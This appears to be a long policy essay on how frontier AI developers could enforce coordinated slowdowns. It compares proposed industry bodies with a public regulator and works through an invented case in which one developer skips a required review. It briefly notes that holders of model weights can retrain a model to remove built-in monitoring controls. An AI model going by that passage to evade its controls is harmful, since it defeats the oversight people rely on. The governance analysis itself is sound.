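OpenAI published its own essay a few hours later, proposing common limits on AI capabilities rather than a matching delay. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

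So within three months both companies had held back some of their work, and neither had got any restraint from the other in return. A committee might have persuaded them to slow down at the same time, so that each gave up less of its position. But that would have been a joint pause, with the legal risk that involves.

### Developers and governments that won't join

Amodei writes that the leading American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up roughly a tenth to a quarter of that lead, and a six-month pause could eliminate it. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also argues that a pause would need both countries to take part, though it suggests that Anthropic's talk of safety serves the company's market position.

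Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. The Chinese government also requires providers of public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, though these rules focus more on content and security than on catastrophes.

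These commitments overlap with American ones, so the two can be compared. An American committee could follow the Montreal Protocol and treat an outsider that proves it meets the same standard as a member. A Chinese developer could then qualify without being judged by its American competitors. It would still have to let someone trustworthy examine its models, and both governments might refuse to allow that.

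Openly released models are a different problem because nobody can recall them. TechCentral, a South African news site, reports that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, defends open release by arguing that security comes from broad access. The committee can't bargain with the thousands of people who may be running such a model, so it has to reach an agreement with the developer before release.

Cloud companies could help to some extent. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models while people are using them, and finds that 15 already have a commercial technical basis. But the methods work best when the company running the model cooperates. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its built-in controls or run it on private hardware. None of the methods is adequate against a capable state.

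The members' own government may also oppose a slowdown. According to TechCentral, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said that "there will not be an FDA for AI". In the same month, the commerce secretary placed two new Anthropic models under export controls, and the company had to disable them worldwide for about two weeks. So the administration will stop particular models without accepting a general system for doing so. It could also press a company to release a model. The agreement should excuse a member that obeys a binding government order, but not one that gives in to informal pressure, and should require the member to disclose the order where the law allows. Otherwise, a company could ask a friendly official for an excuse to break its promise.

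### Entry and exit clauses compared

| Clause | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum membership before the promise takes effect | No company has to hold back alone | A single essential holdout can prevent the start |
| Notice before leaving | The others get time to prepare | A company in a hurry may simply break the promise |
| Deposit forfeited on early exit | Leaving costs money even if the contest is about to end | Too large a deposit discourages companies from joining |
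| Buyers or suppliers that deal only with members | Outsiders lose sales or computing power | Some outsiders can manage without them |
| Release if an outsider pulls ahead | Companies have less to fear from joining | A member that wants to race can claim that the outsider is ahead |

A minimum-membership trigger works well at the start but does not keep the group growing. Suppose there are six developers, holding back costs a company 10 a quarter, and each company that holds back gives all six, itself included, a benefit of 3. A company that holds back alone loses 7, so none wants to go first. With four members, each gains 12 at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 2. If the agreement lapses whenever membership falls below four, none of the four wants to leave, because it would lose that net gain.

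The fifth company has no such reason to join. It already gains 12 a quarter without contributing anything and would gain only 5 by joining, so it would join only if staying out lost it more than 7 a quarter. The designer could raise the trigger to all six companies. Each would then earn 8, and none could leave without ending the agreement, but any one company could stop the agreement from starting. The Montreal Protocol avoided that choice by setting the threshold at two-thirds and adding trade limits to bring in the rest. The trigger for AI should count computing power as well as companies, since having four small developers join would not reassure a large one.

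The closest equivalent to those trade limits is probably the certificate of good standing suggested earlier, if enough buyers and suppliers independently insist on it. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission quoted by TechCentral, credits the success of the Financial Action Task Force to real penalties for non-compliance. This intergovernmental body lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, which makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business with them, even if those countries aren't members. Such pressure would have little effect on a Chinese developer that sells mainly in China.

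Members of the Montreal Protocol must give a year's notice before they leave. A year would be too long for AI developers, because most companies' lead over their rivals is shorter than that, and a company that wanted to leave would be tempted to cheat instead. Three months might be realistic. During that time, the departing member would stay bound by its promise and keep its evaluators, and it would get its deposit back at the end if it had complied. A member that could make an extra $1 billion of profit by leaving at once should forfeit more than $1 billion if it does.

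### How a member could abuse the release clause

Companies will probably insist on a clause that releases them from their commitments if an outsider pulls ahead, and Anthropic's 2026 policy has a similar limit. Without such a clause, an agreement could let the least careful developer take the lead. But the members that most want to race will also be the first to find evidence that an outsider has pulled ahead.

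Members would have plenty of tests to choose from. Suppose an outsider is four months behind, and each test of its position has a typical error (standard deviation) of three months. A single test will wrongly show the outsider ahead about 9% of the time. If a member can run five independent tests and present whichever it likes, at least one will show the outsider ahead about 38% of the time.

Even if companies agree on a single measure, their scores may not be comparable. OpenAI's proposed limits would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, so their perplexity per piece is lower and they look more advanced than they are. If two models predict a whole text equally well but one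 divides it into 30% more pieces, that model's score on the usual logarithmic scale is about 23% lower.

A member could also help create the conditions that free it from its commitments by investing in the outsider, selling it chips, or publishing research that lets it catch up. Freeing one member could also lead to others being freed, because a member that resumes full speed gives every remaining member a new competitor to worry about.

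The agreement should name one measure in advance and have an outside evaluator apply it equally to every company. The non-member should have to lead on two tests a month apart, and a member that had helped it should not be able to use the clause. A successful claim should free members only from the promised delay, not from safety tests or security rules, and the delay should apply again once the non-member loses its lead. These conditions would stop most false claims, but they would also give a non-member that really is ahead an extra month's head start.

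None of them solves the problem of unreleased models. If a member says that a Chinese laboratory has a secret model far ahead of anything on the market, the committee can't disprove it, and the member may honestly believe it. Counting only released models would rule out such claims, but members would then stay bound for some time after a secret programme had overtaken them.

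## Judging the bodies AI developers have proposed

No AI industry body has yet had to rule on a claim like that, because none can punish a developer for breaking a promise. Developers and researchers have proposed several bodies that might be able to. A company considering joining one would want to know who decides whether it is in breach, what counts as a breach, who establishes the facts, what the penalty is, whether it can appeal, and what happens to competitors that stay out.

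### What each scheme would do

The Frontier Model Forum has existed since 2023. Its founding aims were to advance safety research, identify good practice and share knowledge with governments and academics, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. A company could join if it built and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to their safety and was willing to contribute to joint projects. The forum could in principle make the safety condition a standing rule and expel members that stopped meeting it. But "strong commitment" is as vague as "robust" in the White House Accord, and the forum's stated aims do not include judging its members.

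#### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme with a more definite trigger. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. The developers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and each resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

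The paper describes four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure supports it. In the second, developers agree with one another to pause under set conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers all agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause. Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow down if its competitors verifiably did the same would fit the second version.

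A pause that binds everyone makes it easier to admit a bad result, because a developer that stops doesn't fall behind its rivals. However, it could stop the industry often. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of failing a test in any quarter, independently of the others, at least one will fail in 41% of quarters. The leading developer would lose most from these pauses, and one that had fallen behind might not mind causing them. A shared auditor at least prevents developers from grading their own models.

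Under each of these versions, a developer would breach its commitment by continuing related work after failing a test, not by failing the test itself. Someone would have to decide whether the continued work was "related" to the dangerous capability, and an auditor that is good at testing models may have no particular skill at settling that kind of dispute.

#### Hassabis's standards body and the planned Authority

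In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, proposed a standards body similar to FINRA, the organisation that polices American securities firms. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. It would start with voluntary reviews of models before release, and passing them could later become a condition of selling a model. While reviews were voluntary, the body could do little to a company that skipped one. Barring a company from the market would be a very strong sanction, but the body would need a government's help to use it, because an industry body can't close a market to a company that never joined.

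Two months later, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times reported on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

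According to Stan, later reports said that the Authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. None of them described any enforcement powers. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.

The Authority does not appear to have launched yet. One news aggregator has described it as already launched, but the detailed reports give only a hoped-for date. On 2 December, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, still found "no real enforcement" of the safeguards that the laboratories had been calling for.

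#### Amodei's coordination step and Altman's forum

In the second step of the plan in his September essay, Amodei asks frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The embedded evaluators from his first step would check whether companies kept to them. He does not give the companies a role in punishing one another, and he says some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

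The New Indian Express opinion article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* questions whether anyone could verify a limit on the speed of AI development. It compares the idea with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei cites a different precedent, SALT, the American and Soviet talks that capped missiles, which satellites can count. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering customers' questions.

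This objection is strong against a speed limit between hostile countries, but weaker within the United States, where an evaluator could be inside the data centre. The evaluator would still have to measure the speed, though, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was too imprecise to show whether the company's pace had doubled.

Sam Altman's proposal, also from July, is an international forum led by the United States. Axios likens it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and countries and companies that wanted access to frontier models and markets would have to comply. Losing access to frontier models would hurt a country or business that rents them but hardly affect a frontier developer, which builds its own. The forum could therefore put real pressure on a developer only by threatening its sales.

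A newer set of promises has no body to enforce it. On 4 December, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at a reception attended by executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. One principle is that developers and the businesses that deploy AI should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles are not intended to shape future regulation.

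### How the schemes compare

A dash means that the published description or press account gives no answer.

| Scheme | Who judges | What counts as a breach | Who finds the facts | Sanction | Appeal | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | — | — | — | — | — | Can join if they build frontier models and meet its criteria |
| Coordinated pausing by agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Carrying on after a failed test | Whoever runs the tests | Whatever the agreement provides | — | Free to carry on |
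| Coordinated pausing with a shared auditor | The auditor judges the models | Carrying on after any member's model fails | The auditor | Whatever the agreement provides | — | Free to carry on |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, under federal oversight | Missing or failing a review, once reviews are compulsory | The body's reviewers | Loss of market access, in the compulsory phase | — | Covered once reviews are compulsory |
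| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | — | Probably falling short of its standards on tests and incident reports | Probably auditors that it certifies | — | — | — |
| Amodei's coordination step | — | Falling below common standards or exceeding a limit on speed | Embedded evaluators | — | — | Left to law and to talks between governments |
| Altman's international forum | The forum, led by the United States | Failing to meet its standards | — | Loss of access to frontier models and markets | — | Lose access without a certificate |

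None of the proposals in the table includes an appeal process, and the only sanctions would come from a government or from an agreement that nobody has yet signed. The proposals are stronger on fact-finding, which reflects the progress developers have made with evaluators since September. Developers have agreed on who should inspect their companies much faster than on what should happen if the evaluators find something.

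Coordinated pausing by agreement could become peer enforcement more easily than the other schemes. It would qualify if the developers could penalise an offender and either judged breaches themselves or appointed the people who did. If they left disputes to the courts, they would have an ordinary contract. In the shared-auditor version, the auditor answers to the developers that hire it, but the pause applies to all of them as a precaution rather than a punishment, so this version would need a separate penalty for a developer that did not pause.

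Hassabis's body could be a supervised form of peer enforcement if people from the industry sat on its panels, as they do at FINRA. The Authority might become an unsupervised form, but its founders would first have to give it the power to punish developers. The power to certify auditors is a poor substitute, because if the Authority removed an auditor from its list for being too lenient, the auditor would lose business and the developer it had protected would hire another.

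The other three are not peer enforcement. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't judge its members, and Amodei's coordination step has no judge. In Altman's forum, a company would answer to a government-led body. The governments might judge one another as peers, but American leadership would make it hard for them to judge the United States.

### The case for a public regulator

Amodei wants governments to do most of the enforcing. In June he proposed outside testing of models above a computing-power threshold. Governments could block or reverse a model's release if independent assessors found an unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarises the plan. By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training as well.

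His main reason is that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*), whereas a committee has no power over a company that declines to join. A regulator can also order a pause without exposing the companies to a competition lawsuit, and it can set minimum standards without negotiating them with the companies it binds. In August, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) published a blueprint under which the federal government would hold each developer's published safety framework to minimum standards, so that a company could no longer protect itself by promising little.

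Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The media scholar David Karpf points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In his longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares while it called for restraint. He accepts that race-to-the-bottom incentives are real but does not think an industry can be trusted to restrain itself.

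INPO's experience at Peach Bottom, where its warnings had little effect until the regulator closed the plant, supports Karpf's point about penalties.

Defenders of a committee can answer that American developers have no such regulator and may not get one soon. Even Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If Congress takes two years to pass a law, developers may release several generations of models in the meantime.

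A regulator can also abuse its power. ARI's blueprint says that the Trump administration is already regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A committee with published rules would at least tell a company what it had done wrong, but a statute could require a regulator to do the same. The complaint is therefore a reason to write the law carefully rather than leave enforcement to competitors.

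David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects to the cost of compliance. In the Axios article that Ya Libnan reprints, he says that "big labs can absorb" it, but that the system would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. The objection is stronger against a committee, because the big laboratories would be writing its rules. A law could exempt small models by setting a threshold, as Amodei's June proposal does.

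These answers justify setting up a committee while there is no regulator, but they are much less convincing as reasons to prefer a committee to a regulator. A committee could also make a later regulator more effective by giving it tested rules, standard logs and a record of decided cases. However, companies might cite the committee as proof that Congress didn't need to act. Members could reduce that risk by stating in the charter that they support replacing the committee with a statutory body, though nobody could make them lobby for it sincerely.

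### An invented case

The following case is invented, including the companies and all the sums. Five frontier developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Damson and Elm, have each deposited $1.5 billion with a bank. Their charter combines rules suggested earlier:

- Before a company starts a training run above a set size, an evaluator who works inside the company must approve its security and monitoring. The review takes 28 days.
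- A separate fact-finder investigates complaints and publishes what it finds.
- Three independent judges and two judges from other developers decide each case. A lottery picks them, and a penalty needs three votes.
- Only the independent judges can order a halt, and two of them are enough. The halt ends when the evaluator approves the run or the judges acquit the company.
- The fine for an unapproved run is $300 million, plus $20 million for each day it continues, up to $1 billion. A company can lose the other $500 million of its deposit only by retaliating or defying a halt.
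- A convicted company loses its vote on new standards, its right to bring complaints and its certificate of good standing for 90 days.
- Three outside arbitrators decide any appeal within 30 days.

Cedar doesn't want to wait for the review and starts its run without approval.

| Day | What happens | Vote | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cedar starts the run | | |
| 4 | The evaluator inside Cedar notices it and reports it to the fact-finder | | |
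| 6 | The independent judges order a halt | 3–0 | |
| 7 | Cedar stops the run, and the 28-day review begins | | |
| 12 | Cedar sees the draft findings and has two days to correct errors | | |
| 14 | The fact-finder publishes its findings | | |
| 19 | The judges find a breach and suspend Cedar for 90 days; Elm's judge dissents | 4–1 | Fine of $440 million: $300 million plus seven days at $20 million |
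| 21 | Cedar appeals | | The bank freezes $440 million |
| 35 | The evaluator approves the run, and Cedar resumes it | | |
| 49 | The arbitrators uphold the finding but drop one day's charge, because stopping a large run safely took a day | 3–0 | The bank pays $420 million to independent safety research and releases $20 million |
| 109 | The suspension ends automatically, with no vote | | Cedar has restored its deposit to $1.5 billion |

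Cedar has gained no time. It trained for seven days, stopped for 28 and then continued, so it will finish on the same day as if it had waited for approval. If nobody had noticed, it would have finished 28 days earlier. In the earlier deposit example, a two-month head start was worth $500 million in profit, or about $8.3 million a day, so 28 days would be worth about $233 million. Cedar was risking $420 million to gain $233 million, which was worthwhile only if its chance of being caught and convicted was below about 36%.

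A longer wait would make cheating more tempting, so the fine has to rise with the length of the wait. The 28-day wait is shorter than both Anthropic's six-week training delay and the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal, as reported in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). If the charter required a 90-day review and kept the same fine, skipping the review would be worth $750 million, and cheating would pay unless the chance of conviction was above about 64%.

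The case also went smoothly because an evaluator was inside Cedar, the facts were clear, and Cedar obeyed the order to stop. Each change below removes one of the conditions that made the charter work.

#### Cedar leads by six months

A six-month lead would be unusual among American developers. Waiting 28 days would use up about 15% of it, so cautious managers might accept the loss and comply. The charter fails if Cedar's managers believe that their next model will decide which developer wins.

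Suppose Cedar thinks that carrying on will raise its chance of winning outright by five percentage points, and that winning is worth $100 billion more to it than staying in the race. Carrying on is then worth $5 billion, more than three times the whole $1.5 billion deposit. With the same five-point gain, the deposit is enough to deter Cedar only if winning is worth less than $30 billion more to it than staying in the race.

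Cedar ignores the halt order on day 6 and forfeits the reserved $500 million. Its fine keeps growing until day 35, when it reaches the $1 billion cap. The deposit is then gone, and Cedar pays nothing more for each further day of training.

The judges can expel Cedar, but that makes it a non-member with a large lead. Once two tests a month apart confirm the lead, the release clause frees the other four companies from their promise to wait. By about day 65, all five may be training without waiting for approval. The members could start with larger deposits, but a deposit of more than $5 billion might keep the smaller companies out, and no deposit would deter a company that expected to dominate the world economy. Only someone with the legal power to shut down that company's computers could stop it.

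#### Cedar has an ally on the bench

Birch gets 4% of its revenue from selling computing power to Cedar, just under the 5% limit above which a judge has to stand down. The lottery gives Birch the seat that Alder had in the original case, and Birch's judge votes to acquit.

Elm's judge still dissents, so the vote on day 19 is 3–2 and the penalty stands. Cedar would go free if any of the three independent judges had doubts. If each unbiased judge has an 80% chance of recognising a real breach, five unbiased judges convict a guilty company 94% of the time. That falls to 82% if one of the five is a committed ally of the company, and to 51% if an independent judge is also absent and nobody fills the seat, because all three remaining unbiased judges then have to agree. The lottery should therefore pick two substitutes at the start of every case.

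The charter is more vulnerable after the verdict. Birch could refund the fine without a vote by taking $420 million off Cedar's cloud bill over the next year. If Birch has revenue of $60 billion, Cedar's bill is $2.4 billion and the discount is about a sixth, which the companies could describe as a reward for a long contract. The charter would have to make reimbursing a fine a breach in itself. The fact-finder would need to see the prices that members charge each other, but must not share them with other members because of competition law.

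#### The evidence is uncertain

The rule covers only runs above a set size. Cedar now says it was testing new hardware with several small jobs, and its logs are incomplete. The fact-finder estimates that the jobs formed a single run of 1.1 times the limit, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.4. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 74% chance that Cedar crossed the limit.

That is enough evidence for a precaution, so the independent judges order a halt by two votes to one. On day 19 the full bench votes 3–2 against a penalty because the evidence is not clear proof. The halt ends and Cedar resumes that day, having lost 12 days.

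If Cedar is innocent, it never needed approval, and the charter has cost it about $100 million through a needless delay. If it is guilty, it is still about $133 million better off than if it had obeyed the rule. It trained for seven days and resumed on day 19, so it will finish as if it had started on day 12, which is 16 days before an honest company could have begun.

Lowering the standard of proof would catch more guilty companies, but about a quarter of the companies convicted on evidence like this would be innocent. It would be better to make missing logs a separate breach, with a fine well above $133 million, because the fact-finder can establish whether a company kept its logs even when it can't establish what the company was training. The members could also require approval for any run that might come within 50% of the limit, so a company that couldn't measure its run precisely would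 have to ask first. Both changes would catch some honest companies that keep careless records, but those companies could avoid the fine by keeping better ones.

#### The government tells Cedar to carry on

On day 8, the day after Cedar stopped, an official calls and says that the country can't accept the delay. The charter does not excuse a company that gives in to informal pressure, so Cedar forfeits the reserved $500 million if it restarts the run. On day 12, a legally binding written order arrives. From then on the charter excuses Cedar, which continues training without the evaluator's approval.

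Cedar should still owe the original fine, because it broke the rule before anyone ordered it to do anything. But the government may also tell the bank not to pay, or ask a court to freeze the account. If the bank is in another country, Cedar's government may have less control over the deposit, but it still has control over Cedar.

The charter has no good way to treat the other four companies. If they stay bound, each still has to wait 28 days before its next run while Cedar doesn't, so a government's decision puts them at a disadvantage. They may ask for orders of their own, and a government that wanted one developer to hurry would probably agree. If the charter releases them for as long as Cedar's order lasts, the treatment is fairer, but one official can then end the waiting period for the whole industry with a single order.

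Some of the charter could still apply if Cedar's government ordered it to keep training. Unless the order forbade it, the evaluator could stay inside Cedar, the company could continue to keep logs, and the members could still warn one another about attacks. Cedar would also have to publish the order if the law allowed. If the law required secrecy, the other members would see only that Cedar had restarted its run and could not tell whether it was obeying its government or cheating.
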